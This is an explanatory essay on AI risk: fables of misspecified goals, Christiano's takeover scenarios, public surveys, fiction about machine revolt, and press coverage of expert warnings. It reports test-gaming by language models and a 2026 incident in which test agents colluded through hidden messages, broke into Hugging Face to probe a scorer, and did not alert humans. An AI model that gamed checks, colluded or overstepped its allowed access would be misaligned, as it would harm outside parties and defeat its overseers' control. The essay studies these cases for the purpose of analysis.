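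The computer scientist Stuart Russell often uses the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched should turn to gold, as an example. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell open their paper with the same myth, and in their telling Midas starves. In Ovid's version, the god Bacchus lets him wash the gift away in a river. The wish is equally foolish in both versions, but Midas survives in Ovid's because Bacchus can undo it.

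Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, from 2003, involves no magic. A superintelligent machine whose supreme goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth, and then more and more of space, into facilities for making them. It does this without hating people. In 2017 the game designer Frank Lantz based a browser game, *Universal Paperclips*, on the idea. The player acts as the AI, starting by clicking a button to make one paperclip at a time and ending by using up the matter of the universe. Most people who finish the game keep playing because they want to see the number of paperclips go up.

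The broom and the paperclip maximizer make it easy to see that harm doesn't require malice, which is hard to show in a film with a villain. (The monkey's paw is a poorer example, since it seems to choose the cruellest way of granting a wish.) However, these stories can leave readers thinking that Midas should have worded his wish more carefully. He would have done better to ask for the right to change his mind, because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem implies that more careful wording removes the danger only if it covers everything that matters, and no one can write such a list.

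### A society that gets what it measures

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano tells a story that does not centre on one machine or one wish. He begins by saying that failure will probably not look like the stereotype of a powerful, malicious AI that takes its makers by surprise.

He starts with ordinary institutions, which already find it easier to persuade people than to help them work out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. Machine learning widens the gap because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep those that improve the measure. In his scenario, companies use it to raise profits, at first by serving their customers and eventually by manipulating them and capturing regulators. Police forces use it to reduce complaints and make people feel secure, and end up hiding their own failures.

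For a while people notice these problems, improve the measures and ban the worst abuses. As the systems grow more complicated, people can no longer do this unaided and hand the work to other AI systems, which also pursue something easy to measure. Meanwhile people really are getting richer, and well-informed observers disagree in good faith about whether anything has gone wrong. A country that slows down falls behind its rivals. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper", and it is close to the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues later described.

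The second half of his story is more violent. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well in order to gain more of it. Such a system would be hard to tell from an honest one in tests. In the story, these systems behave helpfully until a war, cyberattack or other shock, when so many automated systems fail together that people can't recover.

The news site Vox retold this half as a story about machines that are good at influencing people. Christiano replied in the comments that Vox had misunderstood him, that by influence he meant such things as control of the military, and that the second half "really is more like Terminator". Carl Shulman, another commenter, said the essay's wording had hidden the robot armies. Christiano accepted that he had not made the end state clear, but he still thought that robot armies drew attention to the wrong moment,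 because by the time they appear nobody can do anything about them.

Another commenter, Wei Dai, worried that a vivid story about one risk would stick in readers' minds and make them think it was the main or only risk. Tversky and Kahneman described this effect, and it applies equally to an essay meant to correct the stereotype.

Christiano told the commenters that in his median outcome, people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, so the story was not his forecast of what would most likely happen. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he guessed that failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation, a figure that already allows for the chance that people succeed.

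### Models that game their scores

For at least a decade, researchers have seen machines score well on a target without achieving its purpose. Kwa and colleagues cite a 2016 case in which an agent trained on a racing video game earned a high score without finishing the course. Greater ability can make the problem worse. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a 2022 finding by Alexander Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often achieve "higher proxy reward and lower true reward" than weaker ones.

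By 2025 general-purpose language models were doing it too. Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, told several of them to win at chess against a very strong program, and some altered the record of the game instead of outplaying their opponent. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, reported a run in which OpenAI's o3 model, asked to make a program faster, found the answer the grader had already calculated, then submitted it.

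In July 2026, AI agents trying to beat a cybersecurity test harmed an outside company. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through the test, each supposedly on its own. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

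The test designers estimated that 30% to 40% of the targets had no solution of the kind the instructions required. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and discovered that they could leave one another messages. Within a week, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got into its servers and read private data.

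Within hours of setting up their message board, the agents had found a way to produce the answer to any of their tasks without doing the task. They did not trust this method, because they had read the paper describing the test and believed that an automated scorer would search their records and disqualify cheats. According to Wijk and colleagues, the attack seemed mainly to be an attempt to understand how that scorer worked, rather than to get answers. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer or its code, and for about 60 it was the main motive.

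The agents had broken into a company to get round a scorer of that kind, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI was not using one. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

The incident is a clear case of the adversarial variant, which the models of 2022 were not capable of. It also shows that agents can do real damage while pursuing a trivial target, with no sign that they wanted to hurt anyone. But a desire to improve their own scores does not explain why some agents gave up their chance of passing to run experiments that could only help the others. One researcher told the investigators that the agents' training had included working with other agents in some settings, which might be why they followed requests from strangers.

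The numbers also make the finding about motives look more solid than it is. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and had far too much material to read, so they relied on an AI model to sort it and had little time to check the results. That model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that took part in the attack. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, so they could not say whether a flawed training target had caused it. According to The Decoder, METR thinks future investigators should ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour.

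### From a flawed target to extinction

A break-in at a technology company is far less serious than human extinction. An argument that a flawed target would lead to extinction needs four premises: the machine has an open-ended goal, power is useful for reaching it, the machine is too capable for people to correct, and people fail to notice in time. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%. They are probably not independent, though, since a machine that can hide its failures is also harder to correct.

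An AI system can interpret a request correctly and still do something else. Many people reject the argument outright because a modern language model can infer that someone who asks for paperclips does not want the planet turned into them. That is a good objection to the fables, whose literal-minded machines now look out of date, but a weaker one to the argument. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents often wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and sometimes that it might be unethical. One refused to take part for that reason, but over 90% of the agents active on the message board at the time joined in. One agent that joined reasoned that the attack was out of scope, but that its task was impossible and its peers were attacking anyway, so it should continue.

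Most jobs are not open-ended. Once an assistant has booked a flight, it has nothing left to maximise, and its developer can also limit how long it runs. Defenders of the argument reply that a capable machine can always make a finished job slightly more certain, for instance by checking the booking again or guarding it against interference. The Hugging Face agents suggest a simpler problem, which is that a narrow task sets no limit on a machine that cannot complete it. Some of the agents spent days looking for another way to pass their narrow tasks. Unlike a paperclip maximizer, though, they had fixed budgets that limited them.

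Few people dispute that power is useful for most goals. It is less clear that training produces machines that seek it, since grabbing power is risky and a system that simply does its job will often score better. Christiano says he doesn't know how often influence-seeking systems would turn up. He worries because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence, while the goal its makers intended is a much narrower target. But developers improve their systems in small steps, and might get the goals roughly right before any system is sophisticated enough to scheme. In the sample of 100 attacking agents, 66 showed a general interest in gaining infrastructure or credentials. They seem to have sought these for the test, which is a small example of how, according to the argument, a search for power begins.

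The premise about correction conflicts with everyday experience, because people routinely switch off and retrain AI systems. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, regular revision is also enough to protect the owner. Defenders of the premise reply that revision works in the model only because the robot moves slowly and does not interfere, and no one can guarantee that a superintelligence would do the same. In July 2026 people could still stop the agents. Many stopped running at the same moment on July 12, probably because an outside process had ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

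Whether people would notice in time is harder to judge. Donald Hobson, commenting on Christiano's essay, argued that a system that learns by trial and error would have to cause several public outcries before it learned to hide its failures. Shulman expected people who had fairly trustworthy AI to use it to repair the rest. Christiano's essay offers the partial answer that people who are good at fixing small failures may never get a medium-sized one that alarms them enough to deal with the cause. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano said that the most likely danger comes in a world where very few humans understand the most important domains.

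One of the Hugging Face investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, calls the incident a major warning shot and thinks it may be the last. A search of the agents' records found at most six that considered alerting a human and none that did. OpenAI had an earlier sign of trouble at the start of July, when heavy use by agents knocked out one of its internal systems. OpenAI investigated, paused several tests and replaced the system, which also erased the messages that agents had been leaving for one another there. It restarted the tests on July 7, and by the following afternoon agents were leaving messages again.

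## Machines that rebel or rule: fiction about revolt, enslavement and control

The agents that broke into Hugging Face seem to have been trying to find out how a test would score them. Machines in fiction usually have larger aims, such as freedom, survival or power over people. Most comparisons between AI and fiction draw on a few works, and the machines in those works differ more than the comparisons suggest.

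### What the machines want

In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein makes a living creature, not a machine, then recoils from him and abandons him. The lonely creature asks Victor for a mate. Victor starts to make one but destroys her, partly because he fears that the pair's descendants would threaten the human species. In revenge, the creature kills Victor's closest friend and his bride. Isaac Asimov, who wrote many robot stories, named the fear that our creations will turn on us the "Frankenstein complex", and the Royal Society's write-up calls it a staple of modern AI fiction. The usual version of the story leaves out that the creature turns violent only after people reject him.

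Samuel Butler's 1863 letter "Darwin among the Machines" applied the theory of evolution to engines and clocks, with people doing the breeding. He developed the idea in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a professor argues that machines will become conscious, as animals did, and overtake humans. The people of Erewhon fight a civil war over his argument and then destroy almost every machine invented in the previous 271 years. Butler's machines have no desires yet, and people serve them willingly by stoking their boilers and digging their coal. He was partly joking, but the idea that a society might give up a technology before it becomes too strong has lasted. In Frank Herbert's *Dune* (1965), the ancient war against thinking machines is called the Butlerian Jihad, a name readers often trace to Butler.

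Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), short for *Rossum's Universal Robots*, is about a revolt by artificial workers of flesh and bone, which a factory sells to the whole world. According to The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’*, the elder Rossum wanted to prove God unnecessary, while the younger only wanted to manufacture. The robots take over all the work, and people stop having children. A scientist at the factory gives some robots stronger feelings, and one of them, Radius, declares that he wants to be the master of people. The robots kill everyone except a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

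They then discover that they can't reproduce. According to *Prove You're Not a Robot* in the Los Angeles Review of Books, the factory manager's wife has burned the only copy of the formula, and the robots will wear out in about twenty years. Two of them fall in love, which offers their kind some hope, but Poynton (2023), in *From R.U.R. to Westworld*, sees no suggestion that humans survive. The introduction to a republished text in the journal Blackbird (2022) describes *R.U.R.* as partly a play about the profit motive bringing humanity to an end. Later robot stories kept the revolt but often left out the profit motive.

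In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), people live alone in underground cells, and a worldwide Machine delivers food, music and conversation at the press of a button. The Machine has no wishes of its own and does not revolt. People forget how it works, begin to worship it and die when it breaks down, though a few outcasts survive on the surface. The story is closer to gradual disempowerment than to a takeover, because people die after losing the ability to repair the Machine, not because anyone attacks them.

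HAL 9000, the computer that runs a spaceship in Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), kills four of the five astronauts on board. *Künstliche Intelligenz in der Science-Fiction*, Isabella Hermann's 2020 article on AI in film, describes HAL as developing a consciousness of its own and turning on the crew. skluug, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains more specifically that HAL kills because the astronauts discuss shutting it down, which it thinks would endanger the mission. HAL gives much the same reason to the surviving astronaut while politely refusing to let him back into the ship. This often-quoted refusal is a fair illustration of instrumental convergence.

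In *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the United States gives a computer control of its nuclear missiles to prevent war. Colossus finds a Soviet counterpart and links with it. When the two governments cut the link, the computers launch missiles until it is restored. Colossus then announces that it will rule the world, end war, famine and disease, and kill those who disobey. The film is less famous than the others, but it is the clearest fictional case of a machine that subjugates people while still doing its job, since humanity survives but loses control of its future.

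In *The Terminator* (1984), the military network Skynet starts a nuclear war to protect itself, hunts the survivors, and sends a killer robot back in time to murder the mother of their future leader. The film also includes slavery, though most people remember it as a story of extermination. A soldier from the future tells the heroine that the machines kept some prisoners alive to load corpses. "Skynet" has since become a common name for any AI system that someone thinks is too powerful.

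In *The Matrix* (1999), machines keep people in pods for their energy and occupy their minds with a simulation of ordinary life. The film popularised the idea that people could be imprisoned without knowing it, and the "red pill" that shows the hero the truth has become political slang.

### Dystopias that people run

In the television series *Black Mirror*, which began in 2011, the machines seldom have goals of their own, and the cruelty usually comes from their owners or from the crowd. In "Nosedive", everyone rates everyone else by phone, and a woman loses her flight and then her friends because her score is low. In "White Christmas", a company copies a customer's mind to run the customer's house. When the copy refuses to work, a technician speeds up her sense of time so that she experiences months with nothing to do, and she gives in. People now use the show's title as shorthand for a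 clever device with a nasty use.

George Orwell and Aldous Huxley supply the models for tyranny under human rulers. In Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), the Party watches its members through two-way screens, rewrites the past and tortures people until they believe what it tells them. An interrogator says that the Party wants power for its own sake and will hold it forever. Machines compose songs and novels for the masses, but people do the spying and torturing. If AI reduces a state's need for staff, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, a modern Party could do without most of the people who do this work.

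In Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932), the state keeps people content. It grows them in bottles, sorts them into castes, trains them in their sleep to like their work and gives them a drug for any remaining unhappiness. One of the rulers explains that the state could easily shorten the working day but chooses not to, because a four-hour day tried in Ireland led to unrest and heavier use of the drug. The citizens don't feel oppressed, so a poll of them would find very little concern.

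These two novels are useful correctives to the robot stories because the danger in them doesn't depend on a machine disobeying.

### Robot revolt as slave revolt

The Czech word *robota* means forced labour of the kind serfs performed, and its Slavic root means "slave", according to The MIT Press Reader. The literature scholar Gregory Hampton slightly overstates the connection when he says in *The Robot Uprising*, an episode of the podcast Imaginary Worlds, that "robot" literally means slave in Czech. The link between artificial workers and unfree ones is much older than the word "robot". The medievalist E. R. Truitt, quoted in Resenha Crítica's *AI Narratives*, finds the wish for artificial servants that spy, guard borders and act as slaves in the Middle Ages as well as today.

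The literary scholar Kanta Dihal connects machine revolt with slavery in *Enslaved Minds*, a chapter in a 2020 history of stories about intelligent machines. She argues that people have always dreamed of a life of ease, and that those who achieved it did so by passing their work to an exploited underclass. Passing that work to a machine with a mind raises a question of justice that a steam engine does not, because a machine that can think might be as justified in breaking free as human slaves were.

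Dihal compares three works with the history of slave revolts: *R.U.R.*, Ridley Scott's film *Blade Runner* (1982) and Jo Walton's *Thessaly* novels (2014–2016). In *Blade Runner*, artificial people escape from forced labour in space and come to Earth to demand longer lives. In the *Thessaly* novels, the goddess Athena founds a city on the plan of Plato's *Republic* and brings in robots to do the heavy work. When Socrates asks the robots questions, one of them plants bulbs that spell out an answer, and the city's philosophers then have to face the possibility that they own slaves.

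On this reading, the fear that machines will enslave people comes from stories about people enslaving others. The owner knows or suspects what he has done to his workers, and imagines them doing it to him. Hampton sees this most clearly in American stories. *R.U.R.* reminds him of European Marxism, but American robot tales remind him of *Uncle Tom's Cabin* and of Nat Turner, who led a slave rebellion in Virginia in 1831. The historian Dustin Abnet, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, says the most common robot story in American science fiction of the 1920s and 1930s had white men using cunning and strength to regain their authority over robots "who should be their slaves".

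A listener who identifies with the slaves may cheer the revolt. *Will AI Remember the Days of Slavery?* (Charles Mudede, 2024) begins with "Clear", a 1983 track by the Black Detroit duo Cybotron. The track celebrates the day machines take over and wipe away everything human, or at least the world of "man".

The reading fits *R.U.R.* and *Blade Runner* very well. It also fits *The Matrix*, because in a 2003 prequel the war begins after a household robot kills the owner who meant to scrap it. It explains much less about HAL, who never objects to his work, or about Forster's Machine, which has no mind to free. The reading matters morally only if the machine can suffer, though a machine with no experiences could still do a great deal of damage.

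Hermann agrees that such films are about people, and cites as evidence that filmmakers cast human actors as robots. The robot Ava in *Ex Machina* (2014) wins sympathy as an exploited prisoner who escapes from her maker, and Hermann doubts that the story would work if a real robot of the time had played her. SFRA Review's *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) similarly describes AI in fiction as a way to examine racism, colonialism, labour and love, among many other subjects. A writer who uses a robot to write about labour isn't making a forecast, and readers who treat the story as one may expect too much of it.

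### Four hopes, four fears and a survey

The pairs of hopes and fears in the Royal Society's write-up come from Dihal and the philosopher Stephen Cave, who found four in English-language Western stories about intelligent machines. One pair concerns work and another military power. In the third, people hope to live much longer but fear becoming more machine than human. In the fourth, they hope for machines that satisfy every desire but fear that people will come to prefer machines to one another. Cave and Dihal think the hopes are unstable, because whatever fulfils one also makes the matching fear possible. In *R.U.R.*, robots take over all work, humans become useless, and the robots then revolt.

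Cave and Dihal then worked with Kate Coughlan of the BBC to find out what the British public thought of these ideas. For *Scary Robots* (2019), they surveyed 1,078 members of an online research panel and weighted the answers to represent the UK. The 85% who had heard of AI read eight short scenarios in random order, not labelled as hopes or fears, and rated each from 1 (concerned) to 10 (excited). Scores of 1 to 3 counted as concerned and 8 to 10 as excited.

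| Narrative | The scenario in brief | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immortality | Medical advances could let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Inhumanity | Enhanced bodies make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |
| Ease | Computers do more tasks for us | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Obsolescence | We rely too much on machines, which replace us in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
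| Gratification | AI becomes the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
| Alienation | We prefer AI's company to that of people | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Dominance | Smarter weapons strengthen our military | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Uprising | Computers become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |

Six of the eight scenarios worried more people than they excited, all except Ease and Immortality. The six included Gratification and Dominance, which Cave and Dihal had classed as hopes. Respondents seem to have reacted to the situations described rather than the cheerful wording. But for each scenario, between 41% and 59% of people fell into neither group, so a typical respondent was not terrified.

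For Uprising, respondents read that AI might enable computers to become more powerful than us. Someone could think this likely without imagining any hostility, so the 30% who did were not necessarily expecting a revolt. Cave and his co-authors also admit that they let Obsolescence and Alienation overlap by mentioning relationships in Obsolescence, so the 51% for each may partly measure the same worry.

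The survey gives only hints about where people got these ideas. Of the 622 people who described AI in their own words, 25% mentioned robots, but only 14 people mentioned fiction. Six of those named Steven Spielberg's film *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, perhaps because its title was in the question, and two named *The Terminator*. People with more education and higher incomes were more likely to have heard the Uprising narrative (47% against 39%). This surprised Cave and his co-authors, because they knew that tabloids often used pictures of the Terminator. Almost 62% of respondents disagreed that they could influence how AI develops. Some blamed companies or governments, and others thought that, as in many of the films, nobody could stop technology.

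### How widely people know these works

In 2019 the German Informatics Society published a survey by the Allensbach Institute, which asked Germans aged 16 and over which machines with artificial intelligence they knew from films, books or comics. *AI and science fiction*, a chapter of a master's thesis, quotes the society's announcement that 76% named the Terminator. The engineering company Yokogawa's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the sample as 1,283 people and reports 65% for R2-D2, the helpful robot from *Star Wars*, and 59% for K.I.T.T., the talking car from *Knight Rider*.

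The thesis cites the survey as confirmation that the Terminator has had a lasting effect on how people see AI. But the figures show only that people know the name, and the next two machines on the list are friendly. Hermann notes that even people who have never seen the films hear about the Terminator, because conference speakers and politicians keep mentioning it. In a 2020 survey of 1,004 people by the German digital industry association Bitkom, 20% believed that machines would one day take over the world, so most Germans who know the Terminator evidently don't expect a takeover. Bitkom suspected that science fiction was shaping the public's picture of AI, but belief in a machine takeover was highest among people over 65, who were around thirty or older when the first film came out.

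Cave and Dihal (2023), in *Imagining AI*, say that Hollywood's portrayals dominate perceptions of AI in the English-speaking West and beyond, even though other cultures imagined intelligent machines long before anyone could build them. In the *Liezi*, an old Chinese text, an inventor shows a king an artificial man that sings and dances. The machine has no plan to rule, but it winks at the king's concubines, and the king is so furious at its bad manners that he nearly has the inventor killed. In medieval western Europe, automata caused unease partly because of where they were found. According to the Royal Society's write-up, Byzantine and Islamic craftsmen kept the art of making them alive after the Latin West had lost it, so western Europeans associated them with foreigners and viewed them with both wonder and suspicion.

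Earlier research cited in *Scary Robots* found that people in Japan and South Korea are much more positive than the British about having AI as a friend. Writers on Japan often point to Osamu Tezuka's *Astro Boy*, a 1952 comic about a robot child who protects people. But a single character can't account for a national attitude, and Tezuka had already drawn a robot uprising in *Metropolis* in 1949. Hollywood now exports stories of robot revolt, but Čapek told one earlier in his Czech play *R.U.R.*

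### Is AI risk like *The Terminator*?

Many people who warn about AI dislike having their concerns compared to films about robot revolts. On the podcast *The Weeds* in 2021, the journalist Kelsey Piper said that films in which robots come to loathe humanity had damaged work on AI risk by making the danger sound ridiculous. In 2018 the writer Sam Harris described the idea of machines spontaneously turning malicious as a cartoon fear. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for more than two decades, complained to Harris about journalists who put pictures of the Terminator on every article.

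skluug, who collects these remarks, points out that Skynet doesn't loathe anyone. In the first film it classes all people as a threat, and in the second it fights back when its operators panic and try to pull the plug. That is close to the experts' argument, in which a machine removes people because they might get in its way. Dylan Matthews, who wrote the Vox article that misread Christiano, had also described Skynet in it as something people built to slaughter people. A reply to skluug, evidently from Matthews, admits that he had not seen the film in a while. The complaint about malice fits *The Matrix* better, since one of its programs makes an angry speech comparing humanity to a plague.

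The film departs further from the experts on consciousness. In *Terminator 2*, Skynet goes online on August 4, 1997, and the disaster begins when it becomes self-aware on August 29. The experts describe no such moment, because misalignment doesn't require consciousness. A viewer who has learned to watch for self-awareness might therefore not worry about a system that doesn't seem conscious.

Fiction gives machines human-shaped bodies mostly because it makes stories easier to tell. The Royal Society's write-up gives three reasons: people take themselves as the model of intelligence, they picture machines doing human jobs, and film needs actors. The AI that the Existential Risk Observatory imagines, which hires people instead of building robots, would be hard to film. Skynet and Colossus, however, have no bodies themselves. The metal skeleton that picture editors choose is a tool that Skynet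 uses.

The film resembles Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's scenarios in its speed. Skynet decides humanity's fate in a microsecond, and they have described a single system that rapidly becomes able to overpower everyone. Christiano's story of institutions that slowly come to depend on machines looks more like Forster's, at least until the violent second half of Christiano's.

*The Terminator* is most misleading about humans' chances of winning. Its resistance fighters can destroy the machines with guns and courage, and Skynet never does anything especially clever. As skluug says, there would be no film if humans had no chance. If a real system were far more intelligent than people, the right criticism of the film would be that it is too hopeful. *R.U.R.* and *Colossus* are bleaker, which may be why fewer people quote them.

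skluug's own case for the comparison is that the film gets two essential points across: people may build AI more powerful than themselves, and it may not share their goals. Somebody who asks whether AI risk is like *The Terminator* is not asking about time travel. An expert who says no, and then describes machines killing everyone, will confuse the listener or seem evasive. skluug also thinks it dishonest to deny a resemblance merely because it is embarrassing, and quotes Toby Ord's view that the asteroid films *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* helped to win support for tracking asteroids.

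skluug's argument is persuasive about honesty but weaker about strategy. Anyone who uses a film about rebelling machines to explain AI risk has to say which parts of the plot to ignore, which isn't necessary with an asteroid film because the asteroid resembles a real one. skluug's two points also leave out most of what experts dispute, such as whether training produces systems that seek power and whether people would notice in time.

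Other critics object that the film frightens people. *Reason* magazine's review of *The Terminator* says that it makes people more "freaked out" about AI than they should be, since experts consider homicidal AI "remote at best". Experts are more divided than that, as the 2023 statement on extinction shows. Piper, by contrast, worried that the film makes people laugh at the danger. Both effects could occur in different viewers, but advice on how to talk about AI depends on which is more common, and only experiments could show that.

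In *Terminator won't save us* (2018), written for the Berlin research institute HIIG, Hermann argued that science fiction distracts from the legal and ethical problems that AI already causes. In a later article, she wrote that films about battles between humans and machines hide the people who design, buy and use the machines. She described an Austrian plan to have software sort job seekers into three classes and concentrate help on the middle one, where it would be most effective. The software does what the employment service wants rather than rebelling, and the people with the worst prospects get less help. The media scholar Luke Goode, quoted in *AI and science fiction*, similarly blames popular science fiction for the narrow choice between technology that "serves us or enslaves us". That choice leaves out systems like the Austrian software, which would serve some people at the expense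 of others.

SFRA Review is more positive about fiction. It accepts that apocalyptic stories may undermine confidence in useful AI, but argues that stories also let people examine their fears, so they can dismiss unfounded ones and seriously consider far-fetched ones. This works best when people discuss the whole plot, but the press mostly uses only the basic outline.

skluug ends with the claim that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because AI might really do so. The history of the stories gives this little support. Shelley and Čapek wrote before there were electronic computers, and they had neglected children, factory hands and serfs to think about. A story that began as a parable about masters and workers can still turn out to describe a real danger, but its long popularity is not evidence that it does.

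## How expert warnings reach the public through the news

Since 2014, scientists and company heads have publicly warned about AI, mostly without describing robots or telling a story. Few people have read their books and letters in full. Most have seen a headline, a quoted sentence or a number, so what they learned depended on which part of a warning was short enough to repeat in the news.

### From a book to a sentence

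In 2014 Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a dense book of more than 300 pages on how machines might overtake people and why their makers might fail to control them. That August Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it on Twitter and added that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In October he told an audience at MIT that if he had to guess at our biggest existential threat, it was probably AI. The Guardian left out both the guess and the "probably" in its headline, "Elon Musk: Artificial intelligence is our biggest existential threat" (cited in Fast and Horvitz, 2017, *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*).

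In December Stephen Hawking told the BBC, in a conversation that began with new software for his speech system, that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He also said that the simple AI of the time had proved very useful, but the warning made the headlines.

Neither Musk nor Hawking was an AI researcher. Through their fame, the warning reached people who had never heard of Bostrom, but little of his reasoning did. Fast and Horvitz quote a 2015 *New York Times* article on what worried people like them. The first worry it listed was that machines were starting to make decisions like humans but "don't have morality". Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on that, because a machine could understand morality perfectly and still pursue another goal.

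In March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch* (2025) quotes the letter's main demand, that every AI lab stop training systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for "at least 6 months". A demand like this is easy to report because journalists can ask the companies whether they will comply. No leading company announced a pause in response. The letter also warned of propaganda and job losses, so editors could choose the danger that suited their readers. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. The press also reported that a few early signatures were false, including that of Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist.

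Two months later the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence, 22-word statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". The statement gave no probability of extinction, did not explain how it would happen and proposed no policy. The Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, told *The New York Times* that a long list of proposals would have diluted the message. The brevity also allowed people who agreed on little else to sign, including Bengio, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

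Readers needed no explanation of the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, because they had just lived through COVID-19 and governments already had treaties, agencies and budgets for both dangers. The signatories were comparing the three risks as priorities, not by their probability or the evidence for them. Epidemiologists can study past outbreaks, but there is no past extinction by AI to study. Even so, a reader could easily have concluded that experts had measured the three risks and found them equal.

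*The New York Times* ran the headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", and the source of the warning mattered as much as its content. A company head who says that his own product might kill everyone is more newsworthy than a philosopher who gives the same warning, though critics charge that such warnings also advertise the product.

### Dates, names and resignations

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It follows an invented company, OpenBrain, almost month by month. In one of its two endings, the AI wipes out humanity with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down in time to prevent this. Dated scenes are easy to retell, and the year in the title gave reporters a date to check. The year also suggested more certainty than the five writers had, since Kokotajlo's own median estimate for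 AI of this kind had moved to 2028 by publication.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, followed in September 2025. The title states the conclusion, so even hostile reviewers had to print it. The book's claim is narrower than the title, because "it" means a superintelligence built with anything like present methods.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a 30-word statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Hinton, Bengio and Prince Harry signed it, as did Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. The unlikely mix of signatories was newsworthy in itself, and many headlines led with Prince Harry. The heads of OpenAI, Google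 DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign, though all three had signed the one-sentence statement of 2023.

The next prominent warnings came from inside a company. In September 2026 the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had quit before his equity vested and had warned that AI could kill all humans. Hinton's departure from Google in May 2023 had drawn similar attention. A resignation gives reporters a named person and a specific event to cover. Giving up money to leave is a sign that the person is sincere, but it isn't evidence that he is right.

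Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the same month. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed putting outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. His rivals responded briefly, with Sam Altman of OpenAI agreeing that "we need to pace the frontier" and Musk posting "Dario is right". A 2026 open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, uses the same verb, which is milder than the "pause" of 2023 and harder to check, since a company can claim to be pacing itself at almost any speed. Unlike earlier warnings, these also had a recent event to support them, the break-in at Hugging Face in July.

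### What a p(doom) figure measures

Interviewers often ask people who issue such warnings for their p(doom), meaning how strongly they believe that AI will cause a catastrophe. Someone who says 10% would be about as surprised by catastrophe as by drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. Nobody can check the figure against past cases, because there are none, and 10% wouldn't be shown to be wrong if the catastrophe never came.

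An expert's estimate of the probability of disaster from AI fits in a headline, and readers can use such estimates to rank experts by how worried they are. The ranking is often meaningless because the experts are answering different questions. Christiano gave several figures in a 2023 post called *My views on "doom"*, Hinton gave his on BBC radio in December 2024, and Amodei gave his at an Axios event in September 2025.

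| Person | Event | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI systems take over | 22% |
| Christiano | Most humans die within ten years of the building of powerful AI | 20% |
| Christiano | Humanity has irreversibly spoiled its future within ten years of the building of powerful AI | 46% |
| Hinton | AI leads to human extinction within thirty years | 10% to 20% |
| Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |

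A reporter could make Christiano look less worried than Amodei, or nearly twice as worried, by choosing a different row from the same post.

Some figures also assume that the AI gets built. Suppose Anna puts the chance of catastrophe at 30% if superintelligence arrives this century, and thinks there is a 40% chance that it will. Her overall figure is 0.3 × 0.4, or 12%. Ben gives 15% as his overall figure. A newspaper that prints "30%" and "15%" makes Anna look twice as worried as Ben, when she is slightly less worried.

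Hinton has said that he would put the danger above 50% based on his own view alone, and that his public figure of 10% to 20% allows for colleagues who disagree. Anyone who averages his public figure with those colleagues' figures therefore counts their opinions twice.

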